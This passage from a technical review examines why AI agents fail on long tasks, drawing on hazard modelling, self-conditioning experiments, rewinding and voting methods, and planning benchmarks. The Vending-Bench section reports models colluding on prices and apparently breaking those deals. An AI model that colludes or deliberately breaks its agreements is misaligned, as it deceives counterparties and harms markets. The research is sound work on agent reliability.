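The longer the tasks, the more of the successes come from easy ones, so the overall success rates make the agent seem less likely to fail as it goes on. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and had suggested that a mixture of more and less able people might explain why human success falls so slowly with task length.

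*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that different hazards within tasks can produce the same success curve. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, and the chance of success on it is exp(−Z(t/s)^k). A curve of METR's form with slope β could come from any k of at least β, given the right distribution of Z. If β is 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising steeply (k = 2), and the curve would be the same. The more the hazard rises within tasks, the more the tasks must differ in difficulty to produce that curve. Hamilton's Weibull fits have the same limitation, since a fitted value of 0.6 shows only that the true k is at least 0.6.

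### What repeated runs add

Running each task twice shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In the example above, the agent succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard, both runs would succeed on 49% of them. If the agent always solved the same 70% and never solved the rest, both runs would succeed on 70%. In the example's mix of easy and hard tasks, both runs succeed on 81% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, which averages 53%.

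This is also the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks, and the match is not a coincidence. With a constant hazard, getting through one hour twice is as likely as getting through two hours once. For other values of k, Zhao squares the chance of success on each task:

[exp(−Z(t/s)^k)]² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

Two successes at length t are therefore as likely as one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. If k is 0.5, the matching task is four times as long, and if k is 2, 1.4 times as long. A researcher can estimate k by finding the matching length in the data, but could not estimate it from single runs, however many there were.

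METR's agents tend to get the same result each time they attempt a task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same outcome for 83% of agent-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans. This shows that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task.

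Zhao estimated k, with a 95% interval, for each of 20 models on Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) and 33 on the original suite (TH1.0). No interval in the main analyses lay entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. Many of the intervals for frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a horizon of at least 100 minutes, lay entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard.

| Runs in the analysis | TH1.0: intervals that point to a rising hazard | TH1.1: intervals that point to a rising hazard |
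|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row guards against an error that can arise when runs that start together share a fault, such as a broken server. The shared fault makes those runs agree more often, so the hazard appears to rise. The third row is the main reason to doubt the TH1.1 result, which disappears when tasks with estimated human times are excluded. The two suites also share 155 tasks, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

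The results hold only if the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun don't distort that spread, and the single-run curve has METR's logistic form. The data can't confirm these assumptions.

Even if k is above 1, the risk of failure may not rise as the agent works. Each task in the data appears at only one length, so treating k as a measure of how risk changes within a task assumes that the first half of a four-hour task is like a two-hour task. Four-hour tasks might instead be harder from the start, so that agents fail them more often than the extra length alone would predict. To separate these explanations, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the first quarter, the first half and the whole of the same task.

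Hamilton's evidence doesn't yet establish that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, and Zhao's doesn't firmly establish that they become less reliable. Zhao's evidence does make a falling hazard less likely for the frontier models on TH1.0.

### Partial credit and unfinished work

Some benchmarks give credit for each part of a task that an agent gets right. Suppose a task has ten parts and the agent gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 90%, but it completes the whole task only 35% of the time. With 40 parts, the average score is still 90%, but the agent completes the whole task only 1.5% of the time. A partial-credit score can therefore completely hide the effect of length. If an early mistake spoils later parts, the score falls with length, but it can still be well above the share of tasks the agent completes.

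When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported a partial-credit score 5.5 percentage points above Claude Fable 5.2's on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The lead could mean that Astra finished more assignments, or that it got further with assignments that neither model finished. The comparison is also uneven, because Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113.

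Two other tests in the same release use stricter scores. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, any submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero in the main pass rate. On AA-AnalystAgent, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. Its average accuracy per attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once.

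METR's time horizon counts only complete successes, but it relies on automatic scoring to identify them. In follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

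## Why errors become more frequent during a long run

METR's tasks differ so much that researchers can't yet tell whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works. A test that repeats the same kind of step avoids most of this problem. If errors still become more frequent, the likely cause is something that builds up during the run.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues built a test to measure execution separately from planning. They give a language model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 40 and the word is worth −12, the right answer is 28. Because the model is given the plan in the words and the knowledge in the dictionary, it only has to carry out the steps.

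In one test, seven models from the 2025 Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

An early mistake makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the model wrongly reports 27 and the next word is worth 10, then 37 counts as correct. Accuracy on this measure fell too, so the models were making new mistakes more often as the run went on.

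Errors may become more frequent during a long run because the context grows longer. Another possible cause is self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors because its context contains its own earlier ones. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. When the record was fully correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that length contributes. The more errors they planted in the record, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. Length can't explain this further drop, since the number of turns was the same.

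Larger models were more accurate on long runs. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 if the record was correct, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a page of wrong sums may be another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model learn a new task from a few examples, so developers wouldn't want to remove it altogether.

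### The effect of thinking before answering

Developers used rewards to train some versions of Qwen3 to write out their reasoning before each answer. The accuracy of these versions at turn 100 stayed about the same even when all the earlier answers in the record were planted errors. The reward training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models work out each new turn more independently.

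Other fixes were less successful. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, and asking it to check its answers didn't remove it completely. Deleting earlier turns from the context did help.

Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words in one go and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are all 2025 models, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The test also covers only a single turn, so it doesn't show how a model responds to its mistakes in earlier turns.

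Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household benchmark ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are weak evidence that self-conditioning caused the failures, because an agent that can't find a better search might also repeat a bad one.

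### Newer tests of the same effect

A test with several jobs in each step can show which one goes wrong first. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag any code that had appeared before.

The model's count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either of two computers, and its additions stayed about as accurate throughout. But the chance of a first error in flagging repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Late in the run, the model was no worse at spotting codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier. Its late errors involved codes from 150 or 300 steps back, or new codes that it flagged as repeats. It wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes before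 step 200 and 39 of 3,740 after it. Although each step looked the same, the model had to compare each code with a growing list of earlier ones.

Serval also planted an error by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each of those later steps would be correct under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used, because the model did add one to the previous count. An agent's record can therefore stay wrong for a long time without any new mistakes. When Serval put the true count before each later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

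Extra text in the context can cause errors even when the earlier answers are correct. A block of irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs. A list of the codes already seen improved the flagging somewhat but also made the count go wrong in every run. In a follow-up with irrelevant text, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when a program that tracked the count correctly put a reminder of it before each message. An agent in ordinary use may not have such a program.

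*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar effect in agents that use software tools. After a failed call and its error message appeared in the record, all six small models tested became more likely to write the same call again. Their most likely output never exactly matched the failed call before the failure, but it did on 19% of the test items afterwards. Most of the effect came from the call's text being in the record, whatever message followed it. This fits the idea that models continue patterns in their context, and it means an error message alone may not stop an agent from repeating an error.

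These newer results come from small models, but the strongest models of 2026 also do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested them on writing code for three-dimensional scenes that unfold in stages. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and one version of the Claude Fable 5.1 agent scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences, though GPT-6 Astra declined much less in a different harness, Codex CLI. The benchmark doesn't show whether errors became more frequent, since a constant 15% loss at each stage would also reduce a score to about a fifth over ten stages. None of these studies planted errors in the record of a 2026 frontier model, which would test more directly whether self-conditioning still affects the best systems.

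### Whether long runs fail in the same way each time

A model that fails a long task might make the same mistake on every attempt or a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a mark, and it misses by 10 cm to the left half the time and by 2 cm to the left the other half. Its average miss is 6 cm, so its squared bias is 36. Its variance is 16, and its mean squared error is the sum of the two, 52. Hägele and colleagues call the share due to variance "error-incoherence", which here is 16/52, or about 31%. This share would be zero if the robot always missed by 10 cm to the left.

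Researchers took at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, though not every model did every task. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error on the questions that models reasoned about for longest and on the repairs that took the most actions.

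Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. Differences between questions can't explain this, but a model may also write more when it is already unsure, so the length may result from the inconsistency instead of causing it. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone isn't the cause.

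Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than small ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent, or more so, on the hardest ones. They did not necessarily make more errors. If a better robot reduced its squared bias from 36 to 4 and its variance from 16 to 8, its total error would fall from 52 to 12, but its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, would rise from 31% to 67%. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimisation algorithm and found the same pattern, with bias falling faster than variance as the networks grew.

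The paper concludes that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper confuses its technical definition of incoherence with the word's ordinary meaning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion about reasoning length. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, defends the approach by arguing that simple measurements are likely to predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments.

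In a comment on the first post, one author agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the results. The author also listed things the study didn't measure, including how closely the errors within a single run are related. Self-conditioning is a relation of this kind, so the study is not evidence for or against it. The study is more useful for choosing a remedy, because it showed that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers but did not reduce the bias.

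### When the harness drops something the agent needs

Deleting old turns works well for a running sum because the latest total contains everything that matters from those turns. An agent that runs a shop needs much more of its history. Suppose it has paid a supplier for 200 cans, which should arrive on Thursday. If the harness shortens the record to "ordered cans", the agent may not complain when nothing arrives. It can lose part of its goal in the same way. If the owner asked it to keep $100 in reserve and the summary leaves that out, it may spend the money on an otherwise sensible order.

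Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has agents run a simulated vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500 and writes 60 to 100 million tokens during a run, while its context holds only 69,000, about a thousandth of that. The harness automatically trims the rest. The agent has tools for keeping notes and setting reminders, but it has to record the right things before the harness trims them.

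Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. In August 2026 it reported results from a version in which three models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because competition can drive down prices and profits.

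An agent may end with a low balance because it set bad prices, not because it lost track of something. A broken promise can also be hard to interpret. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. It may have lost the proposal when the harness trimmed its context, or it may have undercut them on purpose. The final balance doesn't show which happened, so someone has to trace the run step by step.

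### Going back to an earlier point

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which an agent lost information from its files rather than its context. The agent, which used GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair a program that reads astronomical images, make a catalogue of the images, and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It repaired the program, but then ran the catalogue tool with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. It later made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. The agent met nine of the ten requirements.

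Starting over restored the files but also threw away the finished repairs. The agent tried this 26 times, with notes from its earlier attempts, and missed at least one requirement each time.

AgentRewind saves the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the context and files from that point and adds the note. In the image task, the agent made the same mistake with the setting, went back to just before the catalogue step, and met all ten requirements.

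Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks with an average of 7.8 requirements each. It raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8% and helped more on tasks that normally took many steps. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues also continued each of 50 stuck runs both with and without rewinding. The agent completed 30% of the tasks with rewinding and 8% without it.

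They then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Success on MettleBench |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Leaving the failed attempt in the context lowered performance by about 22 percentage points. Self-conditioning could explain this, but so could wrong conclusions the agent had reached during the attempt. Failing to restore the files reduced performance by twice as much, and the agent did worse than with no rewinding at all, probably because its context no longer matched the files.

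AgentRewind can't undo an email or a payment, because it restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It also depends on an outside check to show when the agent is stuck. In MettleBench, a program reported the first failed requirement to the agent after each submission. An agent running a shop, by contrast, might not learn of a mistaken order until the bill arrived.

### Training agents to notice their own errors

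Some errors need no checkpoint because the agent can correct them with another action. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes an agent that had to set a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent calculated that this was $2,857.14 but set the limit at 20,000. In the next step it noticed the mistake and changed the limit.

Such corrections are rare in small models. Li and Cai ran Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks for agents that use tools, and used GPT-5.6 Terra to look for mistakes. It found at least one in 84% of the runs. The agent later corrected 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected all of them in only 14% of the runs that had any. These figures rely on GPT-5.6 Terra's judgments, some of which may be wrong.

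ReflectPO trains an agent on corrected versions of its own attempts:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times.
2. The software looks for a point where a better and a worse attempt diverged, or where the agent went round in a loop.
3. A stronger model writes a hint about what went wrong.
4. The agent resumes from a saved point after the mistake, with the hint in its context.
5. Training rewards the new actions according to how much better the result was than the original. It removes the hint first, so that the agent learns to make the correction without help.

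The method raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 39.6 to 45.4 and the smaller Qwen3-4B's from 33.2 to 36.6. Standard reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's score to 41.3. About half of the method's further gain over that came from a better way of assigning credit to individual actions, before Li and Cai added any corrected attempts.

ReflectPO improved recovery only slightly. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, it raised the share of wrong steps that the agent corrected by 2.5 percentage points, and the share of runs in which the agent corrected every error by 2.7 points. The trained agent scored higher partly because it made fewer errors, but it still left most of its errors uncorrected.

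### Voting on each step

A harness can also catch errors before the agent acts on them, by asking a model for the same step several times and using the majority answer. Suppose each answer is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. With three votes, the majority is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. Two wrong votes might also disagree with each other, in which case there is no majority and the harness can ask again.

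The gain from voting depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Suppose half of them come from a shared cause, such as a misleading instruction, that makes all the voters wrong at once. Three votes then reduce the error rate only from 1% to about 0.51%, and adding more votes can't bring it below 0.5%. If all the errors are shared, voting doesn't reduce the error rate.

| Method | Error per step | Steps at 50% success |
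|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1% | 69 |
| Three votes, independent errors | 0.03% | about 2,300 |
| Three votes, half the errors shared | 0.51% | about 136 |
| Three votes, all errors shared | 1% | 69 |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents a system called MAKER, which uses voting on each step to solve the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Ordinary models usually succeed with up to five or six discs and fail almost completely with more, but MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

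With a 1% error rate and five independent votes per move, the chance of completing the whole puzzle would be about 0.003%, but with seven votes it would be about 70%. Success on the puzzle doesn't show that voting would work as well in a shop or an office. The best moves in the puzzle follow a known rule, so a short program could also solve it. A message to a supplier can be worded correctly in many ways, which makes votes harder to count.

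Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of words a model could add up in one turn. This is probably because the researchers could vote only on the final total. If each of 100 additions is right 99% of the time, a single attempt gives the right total 37% of the time. At least two of three attempts are right only 30% of the time, whereas voting among three attempts at each addition would give the right total 97% of the time.

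Even step-by-step voting can fail if all the voters read the same faulty record. In Serval's experiment, the model continued from the planted count in every run, so three copies reading that record would probably have agreed on the wrong number.

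## Choosing the right sequence of steps

Unlike the running-sum test, most tasks leave an agent to work out for itself which steps to take and in what order.

### What a planning problem consists of

Researchers often study planning in a simplified form, called classical planning, in which the agent has complete information and every action has a certain result. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The next state is therefore

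s′ = (s − facts made false) + facts made true

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one in which every part of the goal is true. An action changes only the facts listed as its effects, and this rule is the usual answer to the technical version of the frame problem.

A standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. To stack A on B, the hand must be holding A, and B must be clear. Afterwards, A is on B, the hand is empty, and B is no longer clear.

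Suppose block C is on block A, with block B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions.

| Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C in the hand, A and B on the table |
| Put down C | All three on the table |
| Pick up B | B in the hand, A and C on the table |
| Stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| Pick up A | A in the hand, B on C |
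| Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

The goal has two parts, and an agent that achieves them in the wrong order has to undo its work. If it puts A on B first, it must take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, A is stuck under both blocks. Either way, it needs ten actions.

### Why searching for a plan can take so long

An agent with b choices at every step has bᵈ possible sequences of d actions. With three choices, there are 729 sequences of six actions and about 3.5 billion of twenty. A planner can save work by keeping track of states it has already reached, since many sequences lead to the same state. But the number of states can also grow quickly. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements when none is being held, while ten blocks have about 59 million.

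A problem with n true-or-false facts allows 2ⁿ states, and even the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is, in general, PSPACE-complete, which means that a computer can do it with a moderate amount of memory, but no known method avoids an explosion in running time on the worst cases. Particular kinds of problem can be much easier. In Blocksworld, finding the shortest plan is hard, but finding a plan is easy because the agent can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, using at most four actions per block.

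Classical planners narrow the search with a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance to the goal. One heuristic estimates how much work it would take to reach the goal if actions never made a fact false. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared its estimates with the lengths of the shortest plans in three sets of problems. The average rank correlation was 0.93, against 0.40 for a neural network they had built for the purpose.

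### How language models plan

A language model writes a plan the way it writes other text, by producing likely next words. A model trained to reason can try several orders of steps in writing before it answers, but it still has no procedure that guarantees its plan is valid or that it will find a plan if one exists. A classical planner can guarantee both if it has enough time and memory.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests how well language models plan without such a procedure. The model receives the rules, the starting arrangement and the goal, and a program checks its plan. The main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and the shortest plan for each problem has 2 to 16 steps.

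A model that solves these problems may be relying on what it has read about blocks and hands. PlanBench therefore includes versions that replace the names with misleading words or random strings. "Stack" might become "overcome", while the rules stay the same. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the rules.

GPT-4 solved 34% of the ordinary problems in 2023 and about 4% of the problems with misleading names. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. On 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%.

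The model also did badly when no plan existed. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 such problems, and it recognised 27 as impossible but produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 ordinary problems in about a quarter of a second per problem, while o1-preview took 40 seconds.

### What the newest models can do

The 2024 scores are badly out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems from eight domains, including block stacking, deliveries and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some problems had up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools. The table also shows Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It had 30 minutes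 per problem.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Renaming still reduced GPT-5's successes by about a quarter, but it reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 6%. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so renaming also increased the computation it used.

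Gemini's reasoning shows that it consistently recognised a familiar puzzle from the rules alone in four of the domains and never did in the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, which was 7% of its successes in the domains it recognised and 5% in the others. If recognition explained its success, random names should have hurt it much more in the domains it did not recognise, so it probably wasn't just recalling known puzzles. It could still have learned general methods from similar ones.

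The totals don't show how much results varied between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, while the planner solved 30. Of the 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and the planner solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. They note that classical planners use far less energy and still have a clear advantage at finding the shortest plan.

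In a more tightly controlled test, Debnath and colleagues renamed more and more of the actions and facts in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. An older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, solved 67.5% with the original names and 40% when all of them had been replaced. More of its actions were malformed or broke the rules, though it never refused to answer. The problems and their shortest plans stayed the same, so the new names must have caused the drop, but its size is uncertain with only 40 problems.

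### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, a river crossing and a version of Blocksworld. The models did well on small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The paper presented these results as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

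Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible to answer as set. In the river crossing, pairs of people have to cross by boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, so failing to find one was not an error. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs can be solved, but it takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, listing them takes more than 300,000 tokens, far above the models' limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves, models could write one.

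The output limit can't explain everything, because the models were already failing at around ten discs, a puzzle whose 1,023 moves would fit in about 10,000 tokens. Sinha and colleagues' explanation is that the models had a sound plan but made errors in carrying it out. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete five discs (31 moves) 73% of the time, eight discs (255 moves) 8% of the time, and ten discs almost never. Its accuracy would appear to collapse even though its ability to plan stayed the same. This would also explain why the method didn't help, and why MAKER could solve 20 discs by voting on each move.

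This explanation fits the river crossing less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs. At 99% accuracy per move, it should have completed 11 moves about 90% of the time. It seems to have chosen the wrong moves, perhaps because the puzzle was less familiar or because no simple rule gives the next move. The small river crossings are therefore better evidence about planning than the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, which is weak evidence. Both results concern models from early 2025. The newer GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

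### Planning with a learned model of the world

In these puzzles, somebody supplies the rules, but a robot in a kitchen may have to learn from data what its actions do, using a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can then plan by simulating possible sequences of actions, called rollouts, and choosing the one with the best predicted result. Each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate. A model that is nearly always right about the next step, as in the taxi-route study, may still predict the result of a long sequence poorly.

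A result called the simulation lemma limits how far the predicted score can be from the true one. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model assigns at most a share m of the probability to the wrong next states. After t steps, the predicted and true probabilities can differ by at most tm. If each step scores between 0 and 1, adding up these differences over T steps gives

error in the predicted score ≤ m × T(T − 1)/2

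With m = 0.001 and T = 100 steps, the prediction can be wrong by up to about 5 points out of 100. With 200 steps, it can be wrong by about 20 points. The error grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as compounding error does in imitation. A planner may also overrate one plan by 5 points and underrate a better one by 5, and so choose a plan that is up to 10 points worse.

The lemma requires the model to be accurate for every action that a plan might include, whereas engineers usually measure its accuracy on recorded data. This matters because a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 50 points, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The plan that the planner picks will have a predicted score of about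 75 on average but will earn 50. If the planner searches 10,000 such plans instead, the predicted score rises to nearly 90, and the chosen plan still earns 50.

The same thing can happen with a single mistake. If a robot's training data contained few closed glass doors, its model might predict that the arm can pass straight through one. The shortest route to the cup goes through the door, so the planner is likely to choose it.

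*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) proposes using only short rollouts that start from states the agent has visited. In the example above, the error limit for a five-step rollout is 0.01 points. The agent uses the imagined steps as extra training data for its policy, and a learned estimate of future reward covers everything after the rollout ends. That estimate can also be wrong, so short rollouts reduce the problem but don't remove it.

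The method worked well in simulated tasks. With it, a four-legged figure learned to run as well in 300,000 real steps as it did in 3 million with a standard method. But the paper's worst-case bound implied that it was best not to use the model at all. The analysis justified rollouts only once Janner and colleagues took into account how well the model had generalised in practice.

### Plans that run but fail later

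An agent that observes the result of each action can correct many bad plans, but some mistakes give no sign that anything is wrong. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls these latent failures. Suppose a robot slices raw chicken, cooks it, and then cuts salad on the same unwashed board. Every action succeeds, but the salad is contaminated, and washing the board afterwards won't help.

SIMMER is a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. Lu and colleagues asked six models to write complete plans for 100 recipes, which needed about 27 actions on average. A program ran each plan, checked the preconditions, and tracked hidden changes such as contamination.

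The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced a plan without errors for only 17% of the recipes. Latent failures appeared in 29% of Claude Opus 4.6's plans and 56% of GPT-5.4's, and the other four models fell in between. For example, the plans often left the stove on after the food was ready. Many of the immediate failures came from the rule that the robot can hold only one object at a time. A robot with two arms might have carried out some of those plans, so the low share of error-free plans partly reflects the design of this kitchen.

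Giving GPT-5.4 feedback after every action cut its immediate failures from 1.75 per plan to 0.06 but raised its latent failures from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback included no warning of contamination, and the extra actions the model took to fix other problems created more chances for contamination.

Lu and colleagues had more success when they instructed the model to predict each action's effects and check for hazards before writing the action down. GPT-5.4's share of error-free plans rose from 13% to 54%. Tracking the state without the hazard checks reduced immediate failures but not latent ones. The hazard checks alone halved the latent failures, so much of the benefit probably came from prompting the model to consider dangers that the recipe left out.

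In SIMMER, the simulator carries out each action for the model. In *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the agent must also carry out the actions itself, by writing code that controls a simulated robot. The benchmark has 410 environments, including the Tower of Hanoi with real rings and pegs to grasp, Rubik's cubes, interlocking wooden puzzles and household tasks. Chen and colleagues tested two agents on 100 of these tasks, each under four conditions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 13.8% at the first attempt and 19.9% within two attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 were 29.2% and 35.9%.

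These figures alone are weak evidence about planning. The Tower of Hanoi tasks need at most 31 moves, and much older models could already solve puzzles of that size in writing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded within two attempts in 50% of the conditions that varied the number of moves on a standard board, but in only 9% of those that used a robot hand with fingers instead of a simple gripper. The tasks in the two groups were not matched, but the gap suggests that handling the rings caused much of the difficulty.

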